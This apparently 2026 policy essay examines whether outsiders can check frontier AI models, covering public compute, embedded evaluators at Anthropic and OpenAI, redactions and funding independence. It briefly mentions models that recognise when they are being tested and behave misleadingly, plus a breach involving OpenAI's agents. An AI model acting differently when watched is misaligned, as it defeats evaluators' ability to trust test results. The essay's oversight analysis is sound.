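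The case for public compute as an aid to oversight is probably strongest where outsiders can test a model without the company's agreement. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, marks its 2025 assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement". It assessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with those companies.

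Small models are limited stand-ins for large ones. A result from an 8-billion-parameter model may not hold for one a hundred times larger, and some of the most worrying abilities appear only in the strongest models.

It is unclear how much public computing time goes to safety work. Someone could count the safety projects in the details NAIRR publishes, but the hours they used would be harder to learn. If safety research got a tenth of the 30 million hours a year that the federally supported GPUs can produce, its share would be worth about $7 million at March rents for an H100. That equals the value of the AI used by 12 median OpenAI researchers.

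### What GPU-hours can't buy

An important evaluation can take little computing. AISI's Zero Energy test had a median cost of $168, but AISI ran it with OpenAI's safeguards off, which presumably required OpenAI's agreement. A university without that agreement could not have repeated the test, even if it could afford the computing.

Apollo Research is an evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, a breach involving OpenAI's agents that arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while its developer is still using it internally. The risk also depends heavily on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to warnings. Some models can tell when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may be misleading.

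OpenAI reports that on August 7 last summer, it restricted where staff could run its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the GPUs assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59.2 percent, but work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. A cloud provider metering OpenAI's total use, as Heim and colleagues propose, would have seen almost no change. Only someone with OpenAI's internal records could have confirmed the cutback on Astra.

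METR has had access to such records at Anthropic. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary by the small news site Bot Mutiny, METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

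Anthropic supplied the tokens free. If METR's staff had used AI at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher and paid list prices, the bill would have been:

2.5 people × 55 working days × $2,400 = $330,000

A charitable foundation could pay for such an assessment, and $100 million would cover about 300 of them. But nobody could have bought the headcount and training data without Anthropic's consent.

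So compute is not the main limit on outsiders' checks of the strongest models, but it still matters indirectly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Testing open-weight models on public machines is a good way to build that expertise.

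### On whose terms?

AI companies have become considerably more open to outside checks in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access close to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the non-profit laboratory Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six staff working inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

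| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators see? | Roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and selected internal tests |
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment; Anthropic has supplied tokens | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers compute and equipment |
| What can the company remove from a report? | Information in narrow categories agreed beforehand | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
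| Can evaluators publish findings on unreleased models? | Yes, apart from the redactions | No |

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report.

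NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts these limits with the "employee level" access that Sam Altman promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is, because bank examiners have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

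### Can critics live on donations?

METR's record suggests that outsiders can check a company's AI systems, up to a point, even while using the company's tokens. In November METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, with access to the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models in question posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

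Anthropic's control is more visible in the published evidence than in the verdict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was free to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which began in August. The narrower redaction categories it announced in October should leave readers more evidence to judge for themselves.

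Readers cannot tell from either case what an evaluator chose to leave out. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for the next assessment, and Anthropic itself holds that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Free tokens, laptops and desks make an evaluator slightly dependent on the company, but the need for access makes it much more so, and refusing payment does not reduce that need.

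Universities that use NAIRR face a version of the same problem, because its donors sit on the committee that matches projects to resources. If a team applies for OpenAI credits to test whether an OpenAI model deceives its users, it can't hide the proposal from the companies, as applicants for government-funded machines can. OpenAI might well welcome the study, but a young researcher who expects to apply for a job there may pick a different subject, and nobody records such decisions.

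A donor could also withdraw because of a critical paper but blame the GPU shortage, and the programme would have no way to tell.

Private money for evaluation is also growing much faster than public money. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Together they would spend at least $400 million a year, nearly as much as the NAIRR task force's whole plan would have cost annually. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reasons to hope that the models turn out to be safe.

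Public programmes could protect critics cheaply. They could reserve government machines for studies of donors' products and keep a company's representative away from proposals about its own models. They could also buy model credits at list price through an intermediary, so that the company would not know which accounts belonged to testers. The tokens for twenty assessments a year on the scale of METR's would cost about $6.6 million, slightly less than NSF pays San Diego each year to run NAIRR.

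Public compute would help outsiders check released models. To check unreleased models, evaluators need the company's consent or a government with leverage over the company. The REA could inspect its borrowers' accounts because it had lent them the money. If Washington granted the cheap loans that OpenAI has asked for, it could require OpenAI to give evaluators access as a condition.
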